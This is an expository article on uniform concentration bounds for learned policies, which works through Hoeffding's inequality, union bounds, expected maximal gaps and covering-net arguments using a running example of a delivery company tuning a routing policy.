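# Uniform concentration bounds for learned policies over a finite population of instances

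## Policies, instances and the gap to be bounded

In probability theory, uniform concentration bounds limit how far averages over a random sample can lie from the averages they estimate, for every function in a family at once. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, trace the first such result to Glivenko and Cantelli in the 1930s. Here, the functions are the scores of policies, which are rules that turn a problem into a decision. A policy tuned on a sample of problems usually scores better on that sample than on the problems left out, and a uniform bound limits the difference.

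### A delivery company and its archive

Suppose a delivery company has 40 depots and records of 500 working days. One depot's orders for one day make up one instance, written x, so the population is a finite set of N = 20,000 instances. Each morning a depot has to divide its jobs among its vehicles and choose the sequence of each vehicle's jobs. If one job runs late, the same vehicle may be late for the next one.

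*Generalization Bounds of Surrogate Policies for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Aubin-Frankowski, De Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for this kind of problem. An arrow connects one job to another whenever a single vehicle could do the two in succession, and each arrow has a few measured features, such as the spare time between the jobs. The policy scores each arrow by multiplying its features by a vector of weights θ and adding up the results. A solver (a program that searches for the best combination) then picks the routes with the highest total score, with every job on exactly one route. Training changes only θ. The company does this slow work offline, using data from past days, and each morning a depot needs one quick call to the solver.

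Performance f(θ, x) is the score of policy θ on instance x, scaled so that 0 is the worst and 1 the best. For the company it could be 1 when delays cost nothing and 0 when their cost reaches some cap. Suppose training uses n instances X₁, …, Xₙ from the archive. Average performance on the sample is

Fₙ(θ) = (1/n) · [f(θ, X₁) + … + f(θ, Xₙ)],

and average performance on the population is

F(θ) = (1/N) · [f(θ, x₁) + … + f(θ, x_N)].

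Write Θ for the set of all parameter vectors that training may choose from. The uniform gap is the largest distance between the two averages over that whole set:

G = sup |Fₙ(θ) − F(θ)|, over all θ in Θ.

("Sup" means the maximum over θ, or the smallest upper bound if no θ attains a maximum.) G is random because it depends on which instances are in the sample. A uniform bound is a number ε that G exceeds with probability at most δ, for some small δ that the user picks. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call a sample with G ≤ ε "ε-representative".

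The company owns the whole archive, so it can compute F(θ) directly, and for one finished policy it probably should. During training this may take too long, because training may try thousands of settings of θ and the true cost of a set of routes may come from a simulation. Aubin-Frankowski and colleagues allow for a few seconds per evaluation. At three seconds each, one pass over 20,000 instances takes almost 17 hours.

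### Why the winning score is too high

If θ is fixed before the sample is drawn, each f(θ, Xᵢ) has expected value F(θ), and so does their average Fₙ(θ). By the law of large numbers, Fₙ(θ) approaches F(θ) as n grows. Hoeffding's inequality gives a probabilistic error bound for a particular n, which the law of large numbers does not.

Now suppose training picks the policy θ̂ with the highest average on the sample. The argument then fails, because θ̂ depends on the same instances used to score it. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, explains that a sampled instance and a fresh one are interchangeable for a rule fixed in advance but not for a selected rule, since swapping them might have led to the selection of a different rule.

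The direction of the error is easy to work out. Let θ⋆ be the policy that is best on the population. On any sample, Fₙ(θ̂) ≥ Fₙ(θ⋆), because θ̂ is the winner there. The expected value of Fₙ(θ⋆) is F(θ⋆), because θ⋆ does not depend on the draw. And F(θ⋆) ≥ F(θ̂) by the definition of θ⋆. Hence

E[Fₙ(θ̂)] ≥ F(θ⋆) ≥ E[F(θ̂)].

So on average the winner's sample score is at least as high as the true performance of the best policy in the class, and the winner's own true performance may well be lower than the best policy's.

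Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate take one shot. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen over a good one. Suppose 1,000 routing rules each have a true performance of 0.5, score either 0 or 1 on each instance, and succeed or fail independently of one another. The best of them will average about 0.66 on a sample of 100 instances and about 0.516 on a sample of 10,000. The law of large numbers holds for each rule, but training selects the rule with the highest sample average, which in this example is the one furthest above its true value.

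If the class is rich enough, a larger sample hardly helps. Seldin gives the example of a learner that predicts from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the learner sees n of them, and the class contains every possible table from ID numbers to "even" or "odd". Some table fits the sample perfectly, but the learner can only guess for the students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the total. Its error on the sample is 0, and its expected error on the population is at least 1/4, however large n is. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that for any training method that sees n of 2n equally likely instances, some assignment of the labels leads to an expected error of at least 1/4, so a better method would not solve the problem.

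The company's routing rule is much less flexible than a free table, since ten weights cannot memorise 10,000 sets of orders. The largest possible gap must therefore depend on how rich the class is. Seldin adds that a plain count of rules is the wrong measure of richness, because similar rules tend to look better than they are on the same samples. This matters a great deal when θ varies continuously, because the count is then infinite.

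The same difficulty arises for policies that make a sequence of decisions. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard bound for a fixed policy, notes that it fails once the policy depends on the sampled episodes, and replaces it with a bound that holds for all policies at once. If G ≤ ε, then |Fₙ(θ) − F(θ)| ≤ ε for every θ, including θ̂, regardless of how training produced it.

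A simpler remedy is to hold some instances out of training. The average score on these instances is an unbiased estimate of a finished policy's performance. As Seldin stresses, the estimate is no longer unbiased once someone uses it to choose between policies, whatever the data set is called. A held-out score also does not measure how much better another θ might have been.

### From a small gap to a nearly best policy

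A uniform bound answers that last question. Suppose G ≤ ε. Then

F(θ̂) ≥ Fₙ(θ̂) − ε ≥ Fₙ(θ⋆) − ε ≥ F(θ⋆) − 2ε.

The first step applies the uniform gap to θ̂. The middle step holds because θ̂ has the highest average on the sample, and the last step applies the uniform gap to θ⋆. So the policy that is best on the sample is within 2ε of the best in the class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the same proof for losses, with ε/2 in place of ε.

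The loss can be as large as twice the uniform gap. Suppose policy A has true performance 0.60, policy B has 0.50, and both average 0.55 on the sample. The uniform gap is 0.05, but training may break the tie in favour of B, and the company then loses 0.10. The tuned policy's own score differs from its true performance by at most ε, which follows from the first step alone.

Only the first step needs a uniform bound. θ⋆ is unknown but does not depend on the sample, so a bound for one fixed policy covers it.

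Training may also stop short of the best sample score. If it ends within α of the maximum, the middle step loses α and the guarantee becomes 2ε + α. The best policy in the class may also be poor, and more data will not fix this. Aubin-Frankowski and colleagues treat this shortfall as a separate term, the misspecification error, and mention one case where it is easy to control. For example, if some setting of the weights reproduces a known heuristic whose cost is never more than 1.2 times the optimum, then the best policy in the class has an average cost of at most 1.2 times the average optimum.

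### Two sources of chance

So far, the only randomness has been in which instances are sampled. A run, meaning one execution of a policy on an instance, can also be random, because the simulated traffic may differ between runs or the policy may make random choices. In that case, f(θ, x) is the mean score of θ on x over all possible runs.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources with the law of total variance. Draw an instance at random and run the policy on it once. The variance of the resulting score is the variance of f(θ, x) across instances, call it V_inst, plus the average variance between runs on the same instance, call it V_run. With n independently drawn instances and R runs on each, the average score has variance

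(V_inst + V_run / R) / n.

More runs per instance shrink only the V_run term. If the company can do a total of B = nR runs, the variance is V_inst/n + V_run/B, which is smallest when n is as large as possible and R = 1. Campelo and Takahashi (2018), in *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison of algorithms*, credit Birattari with the advice to use as many instances as possible and run each algorithm once on each. With V_inst = 0.04, V_run = 0.05 and a total of 10,000 runs, the standard error is 0.003 for 10,000 instances run once and 0.0067 for 1,000 instances run ten times.

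If the instances in hand are the only ones that matter, V_inst drops out, as Wang notes, and only repeated runs can reduce the error.

It also matters whether the aim is to score one policy or to compare two. Wang's data come from tests of language models, where each question is an instance and generating an answer is a run. When two models answered the same questions, the runs usually added more noise to the comparison than the choice of questions did. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half that due to the answers. The same questions are hard for similar models, so the shared difficulty cancels in the comparison.

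At the delivery company, a sample with too many snowy days probably lowers the average of every routing rule by a similar amount, which hardly affects the choice between rules. The uniform gap still includes the whole drop, so 2ε can overestimate what the company loses by picking θ̂.

### Three ways to draw the sample

*Independent draws from a distribution.* This is the usual setting in learning theory, and Aubin-Frankowski and colleagues use it too. An unknown distribution generates the instances independently, and F(θ) is the expected performance under that distribution instead of an average over N items. The archive is then only a sample, and the target includes future days.

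In *draws with replacement from the N instances*, the company picks an archive entry uniformly at random, puts it back, and picks again. These draws are also independent, and the distribution is uniform on the archive, so every theorem for independent draws applies and F(θ) is the population average. But some instances are drawn more than once, so 10,000 draws from 20,000 instances include only about 7,870 distinct ones. In Seldin's birthday example, this repetition raises the expected gap from 0.25 to about 0.30.

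*Draws without replacement.* The company never picks the same entry twice. Each draw still has expected value F(θ) for a fixed θ, but the draws now depend on each other, since every pick changes what remains. Bardenet and Maillard (2013), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, recall a result of Hoeffding's by which standard bounds for draws with replacement carry over to this case. They are often too cautious there, because the sample average equals F(θ) exactly once n reaches N. (Chance between runs, if there is any, remains even then.)

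When the company samples from its own archive, with or without replacement, all the randomness comes from its random number generator. The bounds therefore hold even if two depots share the same storm or one week resembles the next. Treating instances as independent draws from a distribution requires a much stronger assumption, about the world itself. None of the three schemes describes a company that tunes a policy on its oldest 250 days and applies it to the other 250. Traffic or customers may have changed in between, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues count the effect of such a change as a separate "external" error, which no concentration bound on the sample can limit.

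### The running example

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Instances in the population | N = 20,000 |
| Instances in the sample | n = 10,000 |
| Performance | between 0 and 1 |
| Parameters | d = 10 |
| Parameter space Θ | the unit ball: all θ of length at most 1 |
| Lipschitz constant | L = 10 |
| Failure probability | δ = 0.05 |

Unless stated otherwise, the draws are independent, so instances are sampled from the archive with replacement. With a failure probability of 0.05, the uniform gap exceeds the bound in at most one sample in twenty.

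The Lipschitz constant L is the most that performance can change per unit of change in θ. With L = 10, f(θ, x) and f(θ′, x) differ by at most 10 times the distance between θ and θ′ on every instance x. This condition is fairly weak, because the unit ball is 2 across and the condition allows a move of only 0.1 to take a policy from the worst possible score to the best. The solver-based rule still violates it. Aubin-Frankowski and colleagues point out that a small change in the weights usually leaves the solver's routes unchanged, but at some point the routes switch and the cost jumps. The running example assumes a routing rule without such jumps.

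## Bounds for one policy, for a finite list, and for every instance at once

A bound that covers every θ in Θ starts from a bound for a single θ. The second step is to add the failure probabilities over all θ, which is crude but loosens the bound surprisingly little.

### One policy, fixed in advance

Suppose the company chooses a parameter vector θ before it draws the sample. Let Yᵢ = f(θ, Xᵢ) − F(θ) be the amount by which the i-th score exceeds the policy's true performance. The Yᵢ are independent, each has expected value 0 and lies in an interval of length 1, and their average is Fₙ(θ) − F(θ).

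Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963) derives several bounds on the probability that this average exceeds some t > 0. The best known of them depends only on n, t and the range of the scores. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) prove it by the exponential-moment method, as follows.

For any s > 0, the average exceeds t exactly when exp(s(Y₁ + … + Yₙ)) exceeds exp(snt). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity exceeds a level c with probability at most its expected value divided by c. Hence

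P(Fₙ(θ) − F(θ) > t) ≤ exp(−snt) · E[exp(s(Y₁ + … + Yₙ))].

Because the Yᵢ are independent, the expected value on the right is the product of the n exponential moments E[exp(sYᵢ)].

To bound one of them, let ψ(s) = log E[exp(sY)]. Then ψ(0) = 0 and ψ′(0) = E[Y] = 0. The second derivative ψ″(s) is the variance of Y when we multiply the probability of each value y by exp(sy) and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Y stays in the same interval under the new probabilities, so it is at most 1/2 from the midpoint, and its variance is at most 1/4. Integrating ψ″ ≤ 1/4 twice gives ψ(s) ≤ s²/8, which is Hoeffding's lemma.

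The probability is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − snt), whatever s is. The best choice is s = 4t, which gives exp(−2nt²). The same argument for −Yᵢ covers averages that are too low. Adding the two probabilities gives Hoeffding's inequality:

P(|Fₙ(θ) − F(θ)| > t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ

|Fₙ(θ) − F(θ)| ≤ √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ),

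where log is the natural logarithm. In the running example this is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.014. Halving it would take four times as many instances. Nothing changes if runs are random and the company runs the policy once on each sampled instance, because the score of that run still lies between 0 and 1 and still has expected value F(θ).

*Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) uses a simpler argument than the lemma for variables that lie between −a and a. The company doesn't know F(θ), so it can only say that each Yᵢ lies between −1 and 1. With a = 1, the simpler argument gives a bound of 0.027, twice as large as the lemma's.

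Even the bound of 0.014 is loose. For a policy that scores 0 or 1 on each instance with equal chance, the normal approximation puts the sample average off by more than 0.0136 in about 0.7% of samples, rather than the 5% the bound allows. Some of this slack comes from the exponential-moment method. For a normal variable with standard deviation σ, the probability of exceeding t is at most exp(−t²/(2σ²)) times σ/(t√(2π)), and the method omits the last factor, which is well below 1 for large t. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), no one improved Hoeffding's results until 1995, when Talagrand inserted missing factors in two of them.

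More of the slack usually comes from the variance, which does not appear in the inequality at all. Bandeira and colleagues give the example of a variable that equals 0 with probability 1 − p, and +1 or −1 with probability p/2 each. Sums of such variables stay very close to 0 when p is small, but Hoeffding's bound is the same for every p. Their remedy is Bernstein's inequality, which for scores with variance σ² becomes

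P(|Fₙ(θ) − F(θ)| > t) ≤ 2 · exp( −nt² / (2σ² + 2t/3) ).

With σ² = 0.04, the bound falls from 0.0136 to 0.0056. At the largest possible variance, 1/4, it is 0.0137, only 0.0001 above the original bound. But to use it, the company needs to know σ² or an upper limit for it.

### A finite list of policies

Now suppose the company writes down M policies θ₁, …, θ_M before it draws the sample. Each has a gap larger than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²). By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them does is at most the sum of these probabilities:

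P( max over j of |Fₙ(θⱼ) − F(θⱼ)| > t ) ≤ 2M · exp(−2nt²).

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy on the list satisfies

|Fₙ(θⱼ) − F(θⱼ)| ≤ √( log(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

For M = 1,000, ε is about 0.023. Wang and colleagues state the same formula, multiplied by the range of the total reward, for finite sets of policies in reinforcement learning. The policies' errors are dependent because they share one sample, but the union bound holds under any dependence. By the 2ε guarantee, the policy with the highest sample average is within 0.046 of the best one on the list.

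The bound for a thousand policies is less than twice the bound for one, and a million policies would raise it only to 0.030. The bound grows slowly because the failure probability in Hoeffding's inequality shrinks exponentially in 2nt². To cover M policies, the company has to cut each one's failure probability from δ to δ/M, which only requires 2nt² to grow by log M. Keeping the bound at 0.023 while the list grows from 1,000 policies to 10,000 takes about 2,170 more instances.

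The union bound would be of little use with a weaker inequality for one policy. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives a failure probability of at most 1/(4nt²). The resulting bound on the deviation is 0.022 for one policy, not much worse than 0.014, but it grows to 0.71 for 1,000 policies.

The list must not depend on the sample. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) likewise assumes a finite set of candidates independent of the data in its bound on cross-validation, where each part of the data is held out in turn to score a model trained on the rest. The bound holds for all candidates at once, and the amount that their number adds to the bound vanishes if the logarithm of that number grows more slowly than n.

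If someone looks at the score of one policy before designing the next, the bound still covers the new policy as long as it was on the original list. Otherwise, the list has to include every policy that the process might have produced. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, count these for scores of 0 or 1. A sample average then has at most n + 1 possible values, so a designer who follows a fixed procedure and sees only these averages can face at most (n + 1)^(k−1) different policies in k rounds. The logarithm of this number is (k − 1)·log(n + 1), which grows linearly with k instead of logarithmically. With 1,000 rounds and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.68 instead of 0.023. Some simple adaptive strategies do produce an error of order √(k/n), so the growth with k is not just an artefact of the proof. Fixing the whole parameter space Θ in advance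 avoids the problem, provided that a bound can cover infinitely many policies.

The M policies also do not need equal shares of δ. Policy j could get δ/(j(j + 1)), which makes its bound √(log(2j(j + 1)/δ)/(2n)). These shares add up to at most δ, even for an infinite list. Earlier policies get tighter bounds, so it makes sense to list the most promising ones first, again before seeing the sample.

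### When policies behave alike

The union bound is exact when no two policies can fail on the same sample. If failures overlap, the sum counts some samples more than once. In the worst case, the company's list contains 1,000 copies of one policy, which all fail on the same samples. The correct bound is then still 0.014, but the formula gives 0.023.

At the other extreme, when the policies' errors are independent, the logarithm is needed. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes that the expected maximum of p independent standard normal variables grows like √(2 log p), which matches the upper bound up to constant factors. For 1,000 independent policies that score 0 or 1 with equal chance, the correct 95% limit is about 0.020 by the normal approximation. The bound of 0.023 is only slightly too large, and most of the excess comes from Hoeffding's inequality, not the union bound.

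Real policies are somewhere in between, and probably closer to the copies. Mania and colleagues compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%.

Similarity between policies can be used to refine the union bound. If policy B nearly always gets the same score as policy A, and A's sample average is not much too high, then B's is unlikely to be much too high either. The sum therefore only needs to count the samples on which B's average is much too high and A's is not close to being so. In exchange, the bound has to use a slightly lower threshold for A.

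Mania and colleagues calculate how many models one can test on 50,000 images so that, with 95% probability, every measured accuracy is within one percentage point of the truth. The plain union bound allows 257,397 models if each has an accuracy of 75.6%, and the refined bound allows about four times as many. This gain is modest because the margin depends only on the logarithm of the number of models. Quadrupling that number is worth about as much as shrinking the margin from 1 point to 0.95.

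Computing each model's failure probability exactly mattered far more. With Hoeffding's inequality instead, the plain union bound would allow only 550 models. The paper's general theorem, which replaces most of the list with a smaller set of representatives, also has large constants. In the running example it gives a bound of 0.030 at best, even if one representative could stand for all 1,000 policies, so the company would do better with the plain bound.

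Similarity can also help with a policy that no list covers. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) takes a model that is too complex for a useful bound and finds a simpler surrogate that mostly agrees with it. The complex model's error is at most the bound for the surrogate plus a bound on how often the two disagree, however the complex model depends on the sample. If two of the company's routing rules choose the same routes on all but 2% of the archive, their true performances differ by at most 0.02.

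Some of the looseness that a union bound adds is unavoidable, even within a family of very similar rules. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (2026) studies rules that classify points by which side of a line they fall on. The bounds are tighter for rules with small errors, so the proof treats each level of error separately and then takes a union bound over the levels. This adds a term of order log log n, which the paper proves no argument can remove for lines through the origin in the plane. In another bound from the same paper, a larger term already covers what the union adds, so the bound gets no looser.

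A uniform bound over an infinite family requires some similarity among its members. *High-Dimensional Statistics* points out that the maximum of independent normal variables eventually exceeds any level as more variables are added. A finite net can cover a continuous Θ only because policies with nearly equal parameters have nearly equal scores.

### Every instance at once

These bounds all concern averages over instances, and a good average can hide bad results on some of them. Each of the company's 40 depots accounts for 2.5% of the archive, so a routing rule could score 0 every day at one depot and still average 0.975 over the population. Miao, Shahbaba and Qu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data*, warn that a single policy for a varied population may serve under-represented people badly, and give rural health disparities as an example.

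Suppose that runs are random and that the company wants to know the performance f(θ, x) of one fixed policy on each instance x. It makes m independent runs on each of the N instances and takes the average for each one. For an instance chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality applies with m in place of n. A union over all N instances then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of these averages is within

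√( log(2N/δ) / (2m) )

of its expected value. With m = 100 and N = 20,000 this is about 0.26.

The estimate of the average over all instances is far more accurate because it uses all mN = 2,000,000 runs. Hoeffding's inequality still holds even though runs on different instances have different expected values. The bound is √(log(2/δ)/(2mN)), or about 0.001.

Most of the difference between 0.001 and 0.26 comes from averaging 20,000 times fewer runs, not from the union. For a single instance chosen in advance, 100 runs already give a bound of 0.136. Taking the union over 20,000 instances roughly doubles it.

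The union bound is also nearly tight here. Runs on different instances are independent, so if each instance fails with probability δ/N, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − δ/N)^N, or 0.0488, compared with the union bound's 0.05. If every run scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, the correct limit is about 0.24, so no proof could improve much on 0.26 without assuming more about the runs.

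Suppose the true performance is 0.5 on every instance and each run scores either 0 or 1. The lowest of the 20,000 averages will then be about 0.30 by chance, so a lowest average like this is weak grounds for redesigning the policy around that instance. The same selection effect, in the opposite direction, makes the winning policy's score too high. To estimate performance on every instance to within 0.05, the company would need about 2,700 runs on each, or 54 million in total. At three seconds per run, that would take about five years on one computer.

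A population average limits how many instances can have low performance, but it does not identify them. If F(θ) = 0.95, the average shortfall from a perfect score is 0.05, so by Markov's inequality at most 10% of the instances can have a performance of 0.5 or less. The same distinction between average and individual performance applies in *Learning to Infer* (Li and Yang, 2026), which trains a neural network on simulated datasets to estimate unknown parameters. Its guarantees about training on a finite number of datasets hold on average over the parameters used in the simulation. Guarantees for each fixed parameter require a separate argument about how well the network can approximate the ideal rule.

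The two unions also combine. Suppose the company wants to choose the best of M policies separately for each instance. There are MN pairs of a policy and an instance, and with m runs on each pair, every average is within

√( log(2MN/δ) / (2m) )

of its expected value, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 policies this is 0.32, compared with 0.26 for one. The statistical price is small, but the number of runs grows from 2 million to 2 billion.

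| What the company wants to know | Data | Averages that must be accurate at once | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good one fixed policy is overall | 10,000 sampled instances | 1 | 0.014 |
| Which of 1,000 policies to use everywhere | 10,000 sampled instances | 1,000 | 0.023 |
| How good one fixed policy is overall | 100 runs on every instance | 1 | 0.001 |
| On which instances that policy does badly | 100 runs on every instance | 20,000 | 0.26 |
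| Which of 1,000 policies to use on each instance | 100 runs on every pair | 20 million | 0.32 |

The union over instances is unnecessary for a policy that has to serve the whole archive, and it would make the bound hundreds of times larger. But if the company promises each depot a minimum standard on each kind of day, the population average is not enough.

### The expected size of the largest gap

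The bounds so far hold with probability 1 − δ. Sometimes the expected value of the largest gap is more useful. Write G_M for the largest of |Fₙ(θⱼ) − F(θⱼ)| over the M policies. Any non-negative random quantity equals the length of the interval from 0 up to its value, and taking expected values of this length gives the formula for tail integration:

E[G_M] = ∫₀^∞ P(G_M > t) dt.

The union bound limits the probability inside the integral to 2M·exp(−2nt²). Integrating this from 0 to infinity gives M·√(π/(2n)), which is 12.5 in the running example, although the quantity being bounded cannot exceed 1. The result is this large because, for small t, the union bound is far above 1, the largest value a probability can take.

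So we split the integral at the point t₀ where the union bound equals 1:

2M · exp(−2nt₀²) = 1, so t₀ = √( log(2M) / (2n) ).

Below t₀ we use the fact that a probability is at most 1, and this part of the integral contributes at most t₀. Above t₀ we use the union bound. The integral of exp(−2nt²) has no elementary formula, but t/t₀ is at least 1 in this range, so multiplying by it can only make the integral larger:

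∫ from t₀ to ∞ of 2M · exp(−2nt²) dt ≤ (2M/t₀) · ∫ from t₀ to ∞ of t · exp(−2nt²) dt = (2M/t₀) · exp(−2nt₀²) / (4n).

The extra factor t makes the integral easy, since t·exp(−2nt²) is the derivative of −exp(−2nt²)/(4n). By the choice of t₀, 2M·exp(−2nt₀²) equals 1, so the right-hand side is just 1/(4nt₀). Altogether,

E[G_M] ≤ t₀ + 1/(4nt₀).

For M = 1,000 and n = 10,000, t₀ is 0.0195 and the tail adds 0.0013, for a total of about 0.021.

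A more direct argument, also in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, gets rid of the tail term. The largest absolute gap is the maximum of 2M variables, namely the M differences Fₙ(θⱼ) − F(θⱼ) and their negatives. Call them D₁, …, D₂ₘ with m = M here. By Hoeffding's lemma, each satisfies E[exp(sD)] ≤ exp(s²/(8n)). Since the exponential function is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

exp(s · E[G_M]) ≤ E[exp(s · G_M)] ≤ E[exp(sD₁)] + … + E[exp(sD₂ₘ)] ≤ 2M · exp(s²/(8n)).

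The middle step replaces the largest exponential by the sum of all of them, which is the union bound in another form. Taking logarithms and dividing by s, we get E[G_M] ≤ log(2M)/s + s/(8n). The best choice is s = √(8n·log(2M)), and the result is

E[G_M] ≤ √( log(2M) / (2n) ) ≈ 0.0195.

This equals t₀. For 1,000 independent policies that score 0 or 1 with equal chance, the true value is about 0.017, so both methods are fairly close. Tail integration is slightly worse here but needs less information, because it works with any bound on the probabilities, including one proved without exponential moments.

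Whether the company should use the expected gap or a high-probability bound depends on how often it will draw a sample. If it draws a new one every month and cares about total delays over several years, good and bad months average out, so the expected gap is the natural measure. If it draws one sample and signs a five-year contract based on it, a low expected gap doesn't protect the company if that sample is a bad one. It should use the high-probability bound, with a δ that reflects how serious a mistake would be.

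Converting a bound on the expected gap into a high-probability bound, or the reverse, can make it much looser. From the expected value alone, Markov's inequality gives a 95% bound of 0.0195/0.05 = 0.39, compared with 0.023 from the union bound. Sharper conversions exist, but they use more than the expected value. In the other direction, a single bound with δ = 0.05 allows the gap to be as large as 1 in the remaining 5% of samples, so it only shows that the expected gap is below 0.073. Tail integration does much better because it uses the bounds for all values of t.

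Expected values also give a better guarantee for the chosen policy. If θ̂ and θ⋆ now both come from the list, then

F(θ⋆) − F(θ̂) ≤ [F(θ⋆) − Fₙ(θ⋆)] + [Fₙ(θ̂) − F(θ̂)].

The first bracket has expected value 0 because θ⋆ is fixed. The other is at most the largest of the M differences Fₙ(θⱼ) − F(θⱼ). Only overestimates matter here, so the direct argument needs M variables instead of 2M and bounds the expected value of that largest difference by √(log(M)/(2n)), or 0.0186. On average, the company loses at most 0.0186 in performance by picking the winner from 1,000 policies, while the high-probability guarantee allows a loss of 0.046.

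## Covering a continuous parameter space with a finite net

A union bound over every θ in Θ gives no useful bound, because the failure probabilities of infinitely many policies add up to infinity. We can instead apply it to a finite set of policies spread throughout Θ, then allow for the small difference in score between any other policy and the nearest one in the set.

### Nets and covering numbers

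A net of radius η is a finite set of parameter vectors in Θ such that every θ in Θ lies within Euclidean distance η of at least one of them. The covering number at radius η is the smallest number of points in such a net. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (2026), which concerns policies trained on previously collected data, defines covering numbers the same way for any space with a notion of distance, including spaces of functions.

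The points −0.5 and 0.5 form a net of radius 0.5 for the interval from −1 to 1. One point would cover a length of only 1, so the covering number at this radius is 2.

Many authors write ε for the radius and call the set an "ε-net". In computational geometry, the same term means a subset of a collection of points that hits every large region of some kind, and its members don't have to be close to the other points. If the points are customers on a map, the regions are rectangles and ε = 0.01, then every rectangle with at least 1% of the customers must contain a member of the subset.

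### Counting the points by volume

Let Θ be a ball of radius R in d dimensions. Place points in it one at a time, each more than η away from all the earlier ones, until no further point fits. Every θ in the ball is then within η of some point, since otherwise θ itself would fit, so the points form a net.

To count them, draw a small ball of radius η/2 around each point. The centres are more than η apart, so the small balls do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius R + η/2. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of its radius. If there are M points, then

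M · (η/2)^d ≤ (R + η/2)^d, so M ≤ (1 + 2R/η)^d.

The inequality also shows that the process must stop. If Θ is only part of the ball, the same argument works with points from Θ.

Volume also gives a lower limit on the size of a net. The balls of radius η around its points must together cover the ball of radius R, so every net has at least (R/η)^d points. With R = 1, d = 10 and η = 0.0001, the lower limit is 10^40 and the upper limit is about 10^43. Only the logarithm of the size enters the union bound, and the natural logarithms of these limits are about 92 and 99, so a more efficient arrangement of points would hardly improve the bound.

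We can also cover the functions instead of the parameters. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) studies rewards that depend on a weighted sum of features through a fixed curve with slope at most L. If the features have length at most 1, moving the weights by ε/L changes the predicted reward by at most ε, so a net of radius ε/L for the weights is also a net of radius ε for the predictions. It has at most (1 + 2RL/ε)^d members.

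### From the net to every policy

Fix a radius η and a net θ₁, …, θ_M before drawing the sample. The rest of the proof has three steps.

1. *Concentration at each net point.* By Hoeffding's inequality, the gap |Fₙ(θⱼ) − F(θⱼ)| at a given net point exceeds t with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²).

2. *Union over the net.* The probability that the gap exceeds t at one or more net points is at most 2M·exp(−2nt²). We replace M by (1 + 2R/η)^d, set the result equal to δ and solve for t:

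   t = √( (d·log(1 + 2R/η) + log(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

3. *Transfer to every θ.* Take any θ in Θ and let θ′ be the nearest net point. Their scores differ by at most Lη on every instance, so their sample averages differ by at most Lη, and so do their population averages. Hence

   |Fₙ(θ) − F(θ)| ≤ |Fₙ(θ) − Fₙ(θ′)| + |Fₙ(θ′) − F(θ′)| + |F(θ′) − F(θ)| ≤ Lη + t + Lη.

Together, the steps prove the net theorem. Suppose Θ lies in a ball of radius R in d dimensions, performance is between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant L on every instance, and the n draws are independent. Then for any η > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

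G ≤ √( (d·log(1 + 2R/η) + log(2/δ)) / (2n) ) + 2Lη.

The net point nearest to the trained policy θ̂ depends on the sample, but the argument still holds because step 2 applies to all the net points at once. The company never has to construct the net, which is needed only for the proof.

Step 3 uses the Lipschitz condition twice, once for the sample average and once for the population average. *Online Causal Configuration for Networked Systems via Doubly Robust Steady-State Learning* (2026) applies the same argument to the settings of a networked system and assumes the condition for both the estimate and the true value. It states explicitly that a finite cover does not establish this condition.

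When runs are random, smooth mean performance is not enough for the theorem to apply. Suppose a policy picks one of two routes at random, with probabilities that vary smoothly with θ, and each run scores 0 or 1. The mean performance f(θ, x) is then smooth in θ, but the scores of individual runs are not. If every θ had its own independent runs, some of the infinitely many policies would succeed in all of them by luck, and the uniform gap would be large. The theorem does apply if the score is Lipschitz in θ for each fixed outcome of the random inputs, such as simulated traffic.

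### The choice of radius

A smaller radius reduces the transfer term 2Lη but requires more net points. In the running example, with n = 10,000, d = 10, R = 1, L = 10 and δ = 0.05, the two terms are as follows.

| Radius η | Points in the net, at most | Deviation at the net points | Transfer cost 2Lη | Bound on G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10^23 | 0.053 | 0.2 | 0.253 |
| 0.001 | 10^33 | 0.063 | 0.02 | 0.083 |
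| 0.0001 | 10^43 | 0.072 | 0.002 | 0.074 |
| 0.00001 | 10^53 | 0.079 | 0.0002 | 0.079 |

Dividing the radius by 10 cuts the transfer error by a factor of 10. It also multiplies the number of points by about 10 billion, but this adds only 10·log 10 ≈ 23 to the logarithm. It is therefore safer to err toward a small radius, which loosens the bound only slightly, because a radius that is too large can make the bound useless.

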